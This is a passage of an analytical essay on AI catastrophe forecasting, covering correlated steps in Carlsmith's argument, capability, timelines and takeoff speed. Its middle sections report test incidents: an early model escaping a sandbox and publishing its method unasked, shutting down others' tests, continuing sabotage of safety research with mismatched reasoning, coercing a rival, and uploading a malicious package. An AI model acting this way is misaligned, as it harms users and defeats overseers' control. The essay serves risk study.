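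When failures are rare, as they usually are in software, the error from assuming independence can be enormous. Eckhardt and Lee considered programs that each fail on about 2 inputs in 10,000, using an invented distribution of hard inputs that they thought was realistic. Having five programs vote would reduce the failure rate by a factor of about 100, but someone who assumed independence would calculate a factor of more than 100,000. Ron and colleagues found a similarly large gap among the 13 Pascal programs in their experiment. Two or more of these programs failed on 419 of the same inputs, when fewer than three such inputs would have been expected if failures were independent.

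Most of the probabilities people give for the steps of the AI argument are much higher than this, so errors on that scale are unlikely. But a forecaster who thinks one step is very improbable should be especially careful to ask whether she would still think so if the earlier steps were true.

### Counting the driver only once

Someone who estimates 83, 46, 62.5 and 56 percent for the four steps, each given the ones before, has already included the driver's effect, even if she has never thought about the driver. If she then reads that common causes can double the risk and doubles her answer, she gets about 27 percent. The correct figure is about 13 percent, and multiplying the overall rates gave half that.

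For the same reason, discovering a common cause is no reason to raise Carlsmith's 5 percent unless he adjusted too little for the earlier steps. Yudkowsky thinks that people usually adjust too little. His example is the election forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of the Republican nomination by listing six stages and giving each a 50 percent chance. Once Trump had got through four of them, prediction markets gave him a 74 percent chance of getting through the other two, while Silver's figures implied 25 percent. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver judged the later stages by his original view of Trump, when he should have imagined what he would think of a candidate who had already won the early ones. The comparison is a little unfair because the markets had months of news that Silver lacked, but it does show how far a later probability can move.

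Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman, who had used a long list of steps to estimate the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional on the earlier steps. If so, raising them further for correlation would have counted the correlation twice. But a reader pointed out that Kaufman gave only about a 3 percent chance that a person would be frozen and kept frozen successfully. If that did happen, the most likely reason might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also improve the chances of revival. The reader doubted that Kaufman had allowed for this at each of about 30 steps.

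In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith says he has been thinking about revising his own probability of Disempowerment to reflect a closer connection with the trillion dollars of damage in the previous premise. That probability would be the right place to make the change. A forecaster who suspects a common cause can estimate each step with and without it, work out the conditional probabilities, and compare them with her original ones. If her original ones are too low, she should replace them, and the product will then need no further correction for that cause.

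## The level of AI capability

One driver to estimate in this way is how capable AI systems become. This is separate from when they reach a given level of capability and how quickly they get there. The same level could arrive in three years or in thirty, and after a decade of small improvements or a single jump. Level, date and speed also matter for different reasons, as they do in a flood. The flood's height determines whether water gets over a town's wall, its date determines whether the town has finished the wall, and its speed determines whether people can get out once they see the water coming.

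At the high setting of this driver, AI systems far outperform the best humans at science, hacking and persuasion. At the low setting, they remain about as capable as the best systems of 2026. How much more likely is each step of the argument at the high setting?

### How greater ability could raise each step

People have more reason to build agents as AI systems get better at planning. Carlsmith adds that for tasks with little training data, the most efficient method may be to train an agent with a broad picture of the world and then adapt it to each task. A system trained for something else, such as predicting text, could also develop the ability to plan. And as systems get faster, waiting for a human to approve each stage slows them down more, so there is more to gain from removing the human.

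A system's capability also affects what a flawed objective can lead to. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, plans its moves, but it models only the game, so it can't pursue even a flawed objective by acquiring more computers. A system with what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness could work out what it would gain from more computing power, or what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off. Unlike AlphaGo's developers, its developers have to make sure that it won't act on such possibilities.

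A more capable AI system is more tempting to deploy because it is worth more, and people are likely to supervise it less. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on its model Claude Mythos Preview, staff review the model's work because it still makes ordinary mistakes, and these reviews would also make sabotage harder. The company expects this protection to weaken as models become more reliable.

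Greater capability also makes correction harder. Carlsmith writes that nuclear contamination is difficult to clean up but isn't trying to spread, whereas a power-seeking AI system would work against the people containing it. A more capable system would do so more effectively, and at the extreme it would have a *decisive advantage*, a lead in capability large enough to overpower all opposition.

### Soares's narrow band

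Some AI systems might be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but not disempower everyone. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares argues that this range of capability is narrow, so developers will probably pass through it without a disaster of that size. Severe warning shots would then be rare, and people who would have responded well to one would never get the chance.

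He expects capability to rise quickly, but he also thinks the usefulness of thinking can change sharply while its quality improves slowly. He says he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he could not do with a million hours by six-year-olds. If a million hours from six-year-olds are useless and a million from fourteen-year-olds are not, a project that has spent years on lower levels might go from the first level to the second in a weekend.

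The chance that some generation of AI systems can do a trillion dollars of damage but can't disempower humanity depends on how large the gap between those two capability levels is compared with the improvement from each generation to the next. Suppose that, on an invented scale, systems can do a trillion dollars of damage from 60 points and disempower humanity from 65. If each generation gains 20 points on the last, and the first could start from anywhere, the chance that some generation lands between the two thresholds is only one in four. If each gains five points, one generation will always land there.

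If the band is narrow, almost any system that can satisfy Carlsmith's Power-seeking premise can also satisfy Disempowerment, and the 40 percent probability he gave Disempowerment, given Power-seeking, looks low. Carlsmith was sympathetic, so he considered tying the two premises more closely together. But he doubted that ability generally comes in jumps. Microsoft Word improved steadily from one version to the next. The first aeroplanes, in 1903, flew only hundreds of feet, and it took time for aeroplanes to reach the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross the Atlantic. Soares replied that getting 90 percent of the way to a world-saving technology would allow many impressive things, but would not save 90 percent of the world. Carlsmith found the comparison between engineers and children more convincing. He thought it plausible that a model with ten times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers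 inside it, would think much better than its predecessor.

Carlsmith also imagined a specific disaster in which an AI system crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people with a biological weapon before an extreme effort, such as turning off the entire internet, brings it under control. He expected bans on research afterward, and threats of war against countries that continued. Soares agreed that this particular event might change people's minds, but he didn't expect it to happen, because the system would have to be dangerous enough to do this and still weak enough to be stopped.

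The argument is weaker against Carlsmith's actual premise than against this example. His trillion dollars is the combined damage from all deployed systems, so many systems could reach it together even if none came close to a decisive advantage, which widens the band. Small warnings can come from systems far below the band, since even those can break into a computer or destroy someone's data. Soares expects people to dismiss failures by weaker systems as the mistakes of systems too stupid to know better. If he is right, small warnings will prepare people less than we would expect from how many there are.

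### What greater ability may improve

A more capable system should make fewer honest mistakes, though Carlsmith doesn't count these as misalignment. It should also understand better what people want from a vague instruction, which matters for alignment if the system is inclined to do what they want.

David Wallace, a philosopher who reviewed Carlsmith's report, suspected a closer connection. He thought that understanding an AI system's goals might be part of knowing how to build such systems at all, and he doubted that developers would teach goals by anything as crude as training data. An anonymous reviewer suggested that developers may need better control over how AI systems make decisions before they can make them more capable. This could happen for commercial reasons, since a company can't give a month-long project to an agent that drifts off task on the second day and has to solve that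 problem before longer projects become possible.

Either suggestion would make the first two steps negatively correlated. People would tend to build very capable agents in worlds where they have learned to control them, so seeing such agents built would be evidence that alignment was going well. Soares holds nearly the opposite view. He thinks that any system able to design something that works in the real world is already planning in the relevant sense, and that making it thoroughly deferential to humans would require a mastery of its internals that nobody is close to having.

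The record up to 2026 counts against Wallace's version. He gave only a 10 percent chance that the kind of systems Carlsmith described would be possible by 2070. Companies have since built capable agents by training them on large amounts of data, without understanding well what goals result. Before training Mythos Preview, Anthropic checked its training tasks for flaws that would reward bad behaviour, but did not catch every flawed task in time. The anonymous reviewer's suggestion has held up better, because the demand for reliable agents gives developers a reason to work on control. But an agent that behaves well in ordinary use will satisfy customers who want reliability, while the catastrophe argument is about rare situations where seeking power would help an agent achieve its goals.

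Capability could also help with correction. Anthropic worked with Mozilla to find and patch security flaws in Firefox using Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. Opus 4.6 turned the flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. In later tests on the unpatched version, Mythos Preview did so very reliably. So greater skill at finding flaws helps defenders, provided that they patch the flaws before somebody exploits them. Soares thinks attackers generally have the easier job, because there are many ways to destroy things and defenders need a particular outcome. Carlsmith puts more weight on the defense that the rest of the world could mount, since it would have capable AI too and would be using it to protect itself.

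He also expects safety research to improve along the way, because researchers will be able to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones and use AI tools to do it. Anthropic's tests give this some support. In its automated audits, one AI model tries to provoke bad behaviour in another, and Mythos Preview was far better at this than earlier models. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview audit itself, compared the results with an audit by Opus 4.6, and found no sign that Mythos Preview favoured itself. That is encouraging, although a self-audit would be worth little if a future model had a reason to hide its faults.

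### Do abler models misbehave more?

The most detailed evidence is about Mythos Preview, which Anthropic made available to a limited group of customers in April 2026. In the system card, its report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far and also as probably its riskiest. It explains this by comparing the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients on harder climbs, where an error does more harm.

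Mythos Preview improved on most measures of behaviour. Deceptive behaviour fell by more than half compared with Opus 4.6, as did the rate at which people got the model to cooperate with misuse. In a simulated emergency that gave models a reason to take drastic shortcuts, Mythos Preview took a destructive action 0.3 percent of the time, the lowest rate of any model compared.

When things did go wrong, the consequences were more dramatic. In one test, a simulated user asked an early version to escape from a sealed-off computer and send the researcher a message. It succeeded, and then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. When a researcher asked an early version to stop one test, it shut down all similar tests that other people were running, despite warnings to be careful. Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents during internal use,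 nearly all before later rounds of training. It thinks the increase came mainly from people giving the model a wider range of work, and less from worse behaviour in the early versions.

A lack of understanding does not seem to explain these failures. When researchers examined the model's internal activity during them, they regularly found representations of rule-breaking and concealment, even when neither appeared in its written reasoning.

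A few measures got worse. Outside testers gave models a half-finished task in which an AI had already begun to sabotage safety research. The later of two test versions of Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7 percent of cases, compared with 3 percent for Opus 4.6. When the models continued, Mythos Preview's reasoning didn't match its actions 65 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for Opus 4.6. The testers never saw Mythos Preview start sabotage, so these cases may not come up in real use. In a simulated business competition that rewarded only profit, an early version of Mythos Preview made a rival depend on it for supplies, then threatened to cut them off to control the rival's prices.

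Anthropic's risk assessment separates the chance that a model attempts something harmful from the chance that the attempt succeeds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an older model does something reckless in 10 of every 100,000 tasks, and that one in ten of these acts causes serious damage. A newer model is reckless in only 4 of every 100,000 tasks, but half of these acts cause serious damage. The number of serious accidents per 100,000 tasks has doubled, from one to two. If the newer model is also given five times as many tasks, it will cause ten times as many serious accidents as the older one did.

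Anthropic writes that it came to use Mythos Preview more widely and with less supervision because the model had proved so reliable. The company put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models", and concluded that safety measures have to improve faster as capability grows. It was also less confident in its assessment than before, partly because the new model was better at acting covertly. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that the favourable verdict depends on the assumption that the tests would probably have exposed a model with consistent harmful goals. That assumption is harder to defend for more capable models, especially if they can tell when they are being tested.

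Results for later models are also mixed. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 was better than Opus 4.7 on most alignment measures, with far fewer reckless and destructive actions. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) still rated the alignment risk from the more powerful Claude Mythos 5 as "very low". But in a cybersecurity incident that Anthropic investigated, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the setting as a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers edited the record to make this more obvious, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still carried out the attack.

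Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The company also had no plans to release a stronger model that it called Model 2, so greater ability doesn't always lead to public release. But as thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company does intend to use Model 2 internally, and the dangers in its April assessment could arise inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* raises the possibility that unauthorised users could get around limits on access to Mythos and cause a loss of control, by accident or on purpose.

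Anthropic's newer models seem to misbehave less often but more seriously. It is unclear how much of this is due to capability, because the company changed its training methods at the same time. It credits the improvement in Mythos Preview both to those changes and to the model's better judgement, and comparing successive models can't separate the two. Anthropic is also assessing its own products, mostly with its own tests. The evidence that more capable models can do more damage is stronger, because it rests on what they can do, not on how they behave on average.

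### A nearly settled first step

When Carlsmith wrote in 2021, it was uncertain whether anyone would build capable planning agents, but companies now sell them widely. Anthropic uses Mythos Preview extensively as an autonomous agent, on tasks that would take a human specialist hours or days. Present systems may not meet every part of Carlsmith's definition, but if the first step now has a probability of, say, 98 percent, no driver can raise it by more than two percentage points. Replacing his 52 percent for this step with 100 percent, and keeping his other figures, raises the total from 5 to about 10 percent. That increase comes from learning that the step has happened, not from a common cause.

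Uncertainty about how far capability will rise can still connect the other three steps. Suppose capability is equally likely to be high or low. If it is high, a misaligned system has a 70 percent chance of being deployed, and correction has a 60 percent chance of failing. If it is low, those chances are 50 and 30 percent. The table, whose figures are also invented, shows three possible effects of capability on alignment. In every row, multiplying the overall rates for the three steps gives 12.2 percent.

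| Probability that alignment fails, high / low setting | Joint risk, high setting | Joint risk, low setting | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 40% | 21.0% | 6.0% | 13.5% |
| 45% / 45% | 18.9% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| 40% / 50% | 16.8% | 7.5% | 12.2% |

High capability more than doubles the risk in every row, but a forecaster who ignored the dependence would be off by at most slightly more than one percentage point. In the bottom row the forecast would be exactly right, because better alignment at the high setting offsets the link between deployment and correction. Anthropic's measurements fit the bottom row if greater ability caused the improvement in behaviour, and the middle row if better training caused it. They are weak evidence either way about deliberate power-seeking by much more capable systems.

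If Soares is right about the narrow band, correction depends more steeply on capability. Changing correction's failure rates from 60 and 30 percent to 80 and 10 percent keeps the overall rate at 45 percent, but raises the true average to 15 percent in the top row and about 12.5 percent in the bottom row.

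## Short timelines

People who expect advanced AI soon often think it is more dangerous than people who expect it later do. The usual milestone is *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary. Is AGI more likely to end in catastrophe if it arrives in 2030 than in 2060, or does an early date only bring the same danger forward?

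### What a deadline does

Carlsmith's premises have to come true by 2070, so someone who expects AGI sooner than he does will get a higher overall probability of catastrophe, even if they think people would handle the systems just as well.

Suppose two forecasters agree that AGI, whenever it comes, has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. One gives AGI a 90 percent chance of arriving by 2070 and the other gives it 40 percent, so they put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 9 and 4 percent. If both think AGI will arrive eventually, they agree on the overall risk, and their estimates differ only because they expect AGI at different times.

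The deadline also affects the later steps, because deployment and disaster have to happen before 2070 too. Suppose any catastrophe is equally likely to occur in each of the ten years after AGI arrives. If AGI arrives in 2040, all of that risk falls before the deadline, but if it arrives in 2065, only half does. A forecaster can avoid this problem by estimating how likely catastrophe is given an arrival date, without setting a deadline for the catastrophe itself.

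Soares's figures show how easy it is to confuse the two effects. He gives the three premises probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 percent, which leaves a 23 percent chance that at least one is false. Of those 23 points, 15 come from the chance that nobody will be able to build the systems by 2070. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* he writes that most of the chance of survival comes from "we have more time than I expect". That remark alone could just mean that a catastrophe might come after 2070, too late to count. But when Carlsmith asked about AGI arriving after 2070, Soares replied that he would give much better odds, so he does think a later arrival would be safer. The published summary of his reply gives no number.

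### Fewer years to prepare

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates how much extra time would reduce the risk. It assumes that the chance of existential catastrophe would have been 50 percent if superhuman AI had arrived in 2022, and that each year of alignment research lowers it by one percentage point. The risk would then be 42 percent for arrival in 2030 and 12 percent for 2060. Both assumptions are guesses, including the constant rate of progress. Progress may slow once researchers have found the easy results, or it may speed up if the number of researchers keeps growing.

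Short timelines would cut off the later years, when a growing safety field would do the most research. *Are short timelines actually bad?*, a forum post from before the release of GPT-4, cites an estimate that the technical safety field was growing by 28 percent a year. If that continued, ten years would contain about 39 times the work of the first year and five years only about 9 times, so halving the time would remove more than three-quarters of the research.

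Early arrival also leaves the rest of society less time to prepare. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which the research group calls a rough note, compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 world, few industries outside software have adopted AI widely, the US government has made no major investment in AI safety research, and no binding international agreement covers the most powerful systems. In the 2035 world, governments and companies have had a decade to get used to AI at the level of early 2026, and eight more years of progress in fields such as cybersecurity. Forethought expects the risk of an AI takeover to be lower in the later worlds, partly because it expects a slower takeoff in them.

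More alignment research would mainly help the alignment step. Laws and agencies could stop a doubtful release, and better-defended computers and experienced officials would help with correction. But none of this is guaranteed to happen in the extra years. *“Slower tech development” can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* distinguishes wanting a technology to come later from wanting it to come *after* something else. Most of the reasons above support the second.

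### Alignment and catastrophe as a race

A forecaster with a background in health economics, who writes as Froolow, built a model in which the outcome depends on which event happens first. Carlsmith's argument covers only whether every step leading to an AI catastrophe occurs. Froolow's model also includes the possibilities that someone solves alignment before such a catastrophe, or that an unrelated disaster, such as a pandemic or a permanent totalitarian government, comes before either.

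The model keeps steps like Carlsmith's and gives each a fixed probability, but it also gives each event a date. Froolow took the probabilities and dates from a 2022 survey of people concerned with AI risk, assumed that AI would arrive before 2070, and ran the model thousands of times with dates drawn at random from the answers. In the model, solving alignment is a single event that reduces the risk from out-of-control AI to zero.

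The median survey answers were 2054 to 2057 for catastrophe, depending on how the question was worded, and 2060 for alignment. In a model that used only these medians, alignment would always arrive just too late. But the answers varied widely, and about a fifth of respondents expected alignment strictly before catastrophe. When Froolow used the full range of dates, the estimated risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8 to 6.7 percent.

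Some of that reduction comes from runs in which a different disaster happened first, so it isn't reassuring. Part of the rest may be double counting. Someone who gives a probability that alignment will fail has presumably allowed for the chance that researchers solve it in time, and the race then subtracts that chance again. Froolow tried to prevent this by separating trivially easy alignment from alignment that takes work, but admits that some survey questions were ambiguous.

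Moving the invention of AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk in Froolow's model. A year of delay lowered the risk by about a tenth of a percentage point, compared with a full point in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* Most of that difference arises because the risk starts at about 10 percent in Froolow's model and 50 percent in the paper. Relative to the starting risk, both estimates are reductions of 1 or 2 percent a year.

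Both also assume that the pace of alignment research doesn't depend on when advanced AI arrives. In a simpler example with invented numbers, catastrophe is expected around 2055 and a solution to alignment around 2060, each with a standard deviation of ten years. If the two dates are independent and normally distributed, alignment is solved first 36 percent of the time. If AI and the resulting catastrophe are delayed by ten years while the expected date for alignment stays the same, that figure rises to 64 percent. But if researchers can find the solution only by studying the advanced systems themselves, it also arrives ten years later, and the figure stays at 36 percent.

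### Calendar time, effort and evidence

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* supports the second version of that race. The company writes that its best safety work has come from working with its most capable models. It has an obvious interest in believing this, but the claim is plausible, since nobody can test a safety technique on a system that doesn't exist. *Steelmanning OpenAI's Short-Timelines Slow-Takeoff Goal*, which tries to state the company's case at its strongest, adds that if only the last few years before AGI matter, it makes little difference whether they begin soon or in a decade.

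Other research can start early. *Are short timelines actually bad?* gives the example of studying what happens inside a model, which researchers have done on networks small enough to run on a laptop. The post adds that such research is quite serial, because each result builds on earlier ones, and that the work people can do in advance tends to need the most years in sequence.

A very large effort at the end might not make up for lost years, even though AI systems could soon supply much of the labour. According to Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, research is limited by whichever is scarcer, the workers or the means of dividing up their work and combining the results. The article is about technological progress in general, but the same limit should apply to alignment. A million AI researchers could run a million separate tests in a month, but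 when each experiment depends on the result of the last, they would still have to run them one at a time.

Lawmaking needs time even more than research does. A legislature has to draft and pass a bill, and a new agency has to hire people and learn its job. More staff would shorten this only a little. I therefore expect early arrival to hurt correction at least as reliably as it hurts alignment, although most published estimates concern alignment research.

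### What an early start might improve

If AGI arrives soon, it will probably resemble current systems, so current safety research is more likely to apply to it. Forethought adds that the current way of building AI may be unusually safe. Companies first train their models on human writing, which teaches the models in detail what people value before later training shapes their behaviour. A system trained from scratch on strategy games would lack this knowledge. A model that knows what people value won't necessarily act on it, but developers can build on that knowledge.

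Fewer organisations can build advanced AI while it is expensive. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* warns that as hardware gets cheaper, small teams without safety staff could start building it too, and agreements between developers would become harder to reach. The leading country may also change. Forethought thinks the United States would very likely be ahead in 2027, but gives China about an even chance of being ahead by 2045.

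Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar argument in a passage quoted in *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*. He thought short timelines with a slow takeoff would be safest, partly because they seemed "more amenable to coordination". One reader replied that this holds only if companies use the time to coordinate, and that the release of ChatGPT had sped up competition instead. Another pointed out that Altman was raising money to make more AI chips, although he had argued against waiting partly because unused computing power would build up.

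A misaligned system would also have less to take over in a world that had barely adopted AI. By 2045 it might be able to take over automated factories, laboratories and weapons, but a society that had used AI for decades would probably have better defences.

Finally, people may waste the extra years. *Are short timelines actually bad?* asks how much of the growth in safety research happens *because* AGI seems near. If that is the main reason, a decade in which AGI looked distant would add much less research than the 28 percent growth rate suggests.

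### Risk estimates for different arrival dates

In September 2022 the forecaster Eli Lifland noticed that surveys had asked about AI timelines and about risk, but apparently never about how risk varies with timelines. His *Forecasting thread* (2022) invited readers of two online forums to give a probability of existential catastrophe for each of several periods in which advanced AI might arrive. A few dozen answered. The table shows the answers of Lifland; Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher; Daniel Kokotajlo, who now forecasts AI progress with Lifland; and Katja Grace, who runs surveys of AI researchers. The last column gives the answers of users of Metaculus (2022), a public forecasting site, to nearly the same question.

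| AGI arrives | Lifland | Greenblatt | Kokotajlo | Grace | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2029 | 60% | 53% | 90% | 12% | 50% |
| 2030–2039 | 55% | 41% | 75% | 11% | 28% |
| 2040–2059 | 50% | 30% | 50% | 8% | 16% |
| 2060 or later | 45% | 28% | 50% | 4% | 15% |

These five disagree greatly about the level of risk, but all expect it to be lower if AGI comes later. From the first row to the last, the estimate falls by a quarter for Lifland, by nearly half for Greenblatt and Kokotajlo, and by more than two-thirds on Metaculus. Nearly everyone else in the thread also expected lower risk with later AGI, though one respondent's estimate rose from 36 percent for AGI in the late 2020s to 63 percent for AGI after 2060.

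Lifland explained why his own numbers change so little by describing three ways to succeed. Alignment might turn out to be easy, in which case the date hardly matters. Hard technical work might solve it, and extra years would help most in that case. Or governments and companies might slow down to allow more time for that work. He wasn't sure a later date would help there, because the leading developers might care less about alignment by then.

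The respondents chose to take part, and most were already worried about AI. Metaculus will not settle its question until 2125, so its forecasters have little to gain from being accurate. The answers also reflect what else people would infer from seeing AGI arrive early, such as intense racing or a fast takeoff. Deliberately delaying AGI could therefore reduce the risk by less than the table suggests.

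### When forecasters expect AGI

Timelines can connect the steps only to the extent that AGI's arrival date is uncertain, and it still is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming it did, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The median date among superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, was 2047.

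Those dates may be too late. The experts also predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluator METR had already measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, expects much faster progress. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when there will be an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. In the simplest model, Kokotajlo estimates that AI already doubles programmers' speed, that the gain beyond normal speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or about 21 months. A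 more cautious colleague puts the probability of an automated coder at 60 percent by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035. These forecasts assume that only technical difficulty slows progress, and automating programming is easier than automating every office profession, so the two groups disagree less than their dates suggest.

Individual forecasts also change. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) notes that Kokotajlo and Lifland pushed their dates back during 2025 and brought them forward again in 2026.

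### The shift for each step

Suppose this driver's high setting is AGI around 2030 and its low setting is AGI around 2060. The shifts below are rough judgements based on the arguments above.

| Step | Shift from early arrival | Plausible range | Main considerations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built | 0 points | 0 | Only a deadline raises it |
| Alignment fails | +10 | 0 to +20 | Less research, but on more familiar systems |
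| Deployed anyway | +5 | −5 to +15 | Fewer rules, but fewer developers |
| Correction fails | +10 | −5 to +20 | Less prepared institutions, but less to seize |

If Carlsmith's figures for the last three steps, 40, 65 and 38 percent, are the midpoints between early and late arrival, these shifts make the probabilities 45, 67.5 and 43 percent with early arrival, which multiply to 13.1 percent. With late arrival they are 35, 62.5 and 33 percent, which multiply to 7.2 percent. The risk is 1.8 times as high with early arrival, about the same ratio as in Greenblatt's and Kokotajlo's answers.

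The dependence between the steps is much weaker than that ratio suggests. If the two settings are equally likely, the true average is 10.1 percent, and multiplying the overall rates gives 9.9 percent. If all three steps shifted by 20 points, early arrival would be nearly four times as dangerous as late arrival, but multiplying the overall rates would still understate the true average by only about an eighth.

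## Fast takeoff

Takeoff speed is a separate driver from timelines, because advanced AI could arrive late and then improve enormously within months. Its high setting here is a takeoff of less than a year, and its low setting is a takeoff of ten years or more.

Carlsmith points out that people often conflate fast takeoff with several other ideas. A fast takeoff could still follow earlier trends, and it need not leave one developer far ahead of the rest. It could also happen without AI improving itself, for example if somebody found the right algorithm when a lot of computing power was idle. But people who expect a fast takeoff usually expect a feedback loop in AI research to cause it.

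### The research feedback loop

AI systems help researchers find better algorithms, which in turn make the systems more helpful. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that once AI can do the research itself, progress could keep accelerating even without more computer chips. All the improvement would come from software, meaning algorithms, training data and everything else apart from hardware.

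The loop could also fade. Researchers tend to make the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work. Let us call software twice as good if it gets the same results from half the computing power, and let *r* be the number of times software doubles in quality whenever the total amount of research ever done doubles. If AI does all the research, and works faster in proportion to the quality of its software, progress accelerates when

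r > 1

and slows down when r is less than 1. Each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, but the AI doing the work is now twice as fast. So each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long as the last. If the first takes six months, the next four go like this:

| r | Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Months for each of five doublings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
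| 0.5 | 4 times | 6, 12, 24, 48, 96 | 186 months |
| 1 | 2 times | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 30 months |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, 1.5 | 17 months |

If r stayed at 2 forever, software would double infinitely many times in less than 21 months. That is impossible, so eventually r would have to fall or something else run short. We can use the condition to judge whether an acceleration would start, but not how far it would go.

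Eth and Davidson think past research on algorithms has produced large enough gains for the loop to overcome diminishing returns. They then consider two other obstacles: training a new system from scratch takes months, and experiments often need a lot of computing power.

The second obstacle changes the condition for progress to accelerate. Suppose research depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, so that four times the labour with the same chips gives only twice the output. Doubling software quality then makes research only 1.4 times as fast, so r has to be greater than 2. In the bottom row of the table, every doubling would take six months.

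Eth and Davidson believe there are ways around both obstacles. Better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs in the past, and could continue to do so. If every doubling of software quality also halves the compute an experiment needs, researchers can run twice as many on the same chips, and the condition goes back to r > 1. A lot therefore depends on whether small experiments show how a method will work in large models. If researchers can't trust a new method until they have tried it on a model as large as the latest one, more efficient algorithms will help them much less, because developers tend to use the compute they save to train larger models.

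Partial automation also limits how much AI can speed up research. If programming takes up half of a researcher's week and AI makes it instantaneous, she can get at most twice as much done. For her to do more than that, AI would also have to help her choose experiments and interpret the results.

### Less time, more upheaval and larger leads

Carlsmith describes three ways in which rapid progress could make correction harder, one of which is that people have less time to learn from failures. After an accident, companies may recall products, and governments may pass laws or sign agreements. His example is nuclear power, which the United States and some other countries cut back considerably, partly because of a few well-known accidents. If it takes two years to investigate a serious failure and change the rules, a ten-year takeoff leaves time to do this five times, but a six-month takeoff is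 too short to do it even once. Speed would weaken slow kinds of correction, such as treaties, more than recalls, which can be much quicker.

Rapid progress would also cause more general upheaval. Carlsmith says little about this, but officials could easily face mass unemployment, a new type of weapon and a dangerous AI failure in the same month. He does mention that a misaligned system might behave well for a long time to avoid getting caught, then begin to seek power once other systems had disrupted society enough to improve its chances.

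The third effect is that a lead of a few months becomes a larger advantage in capability. If capability doubles every *d* months, a developer who is *L* months ahead has an advantage of

2^(L/d)

For a lead of six months, this gives:

| Capability doubles every | Advantage from a six-month lead |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 2 times |
| 3 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

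This can happen even if the follower still reaches every level exactly six months after the leader, because AI advances much further in those six months.

Whether a factor of 64 is a decisive advantage and a factor of 1.4 a harmless one depends partly on each side's starting position. If the factor measures how much a system gets out of its chips, an advantage of 64 is like having 64 times as many chips as a rival with the same software. A chess program with that much extra computing power would be the favourite in an even game, but it could still lose if it started without its queen. In a contest for real power, the starting position includes armies, money and control of factories.

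The leader also has only six months before the follower reaches the same level, and some things take time however clever the planner is. Carlsmith notes that technology often requires laboratories, workers and physical experiments, and that chip factories cost billions of dollars. A system that outperforms any individual might still not outperform a large organisation with good tools. Even a big advantage in weapons doesn't always lead to conquest. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and didn't take over the world.

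On the other hand, an advantage of 1.4 could be decisive if it carried the leader past an important threshold, such as being able to break into computers faster than their owners can repair them. Carlsmith finds it plausible that a developer or a misaligned AI system could turn a realistic lead into a decisive advantage. He accepts that anyone who believes this has to explain why nobody has taken over the world already. His answer is that advanced AI would make technology more powerful and faster-changing than in any earlier contest.

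A lead can also make correction easier. If the leading developer is careful and its system is aligned, being 64 times ahead would help it contain misaligned systems built by others. So it is mainly when the leading developer's own system is misaligned that this third effect makes correction more likely to fail.

### How speed could cause alignment to fail

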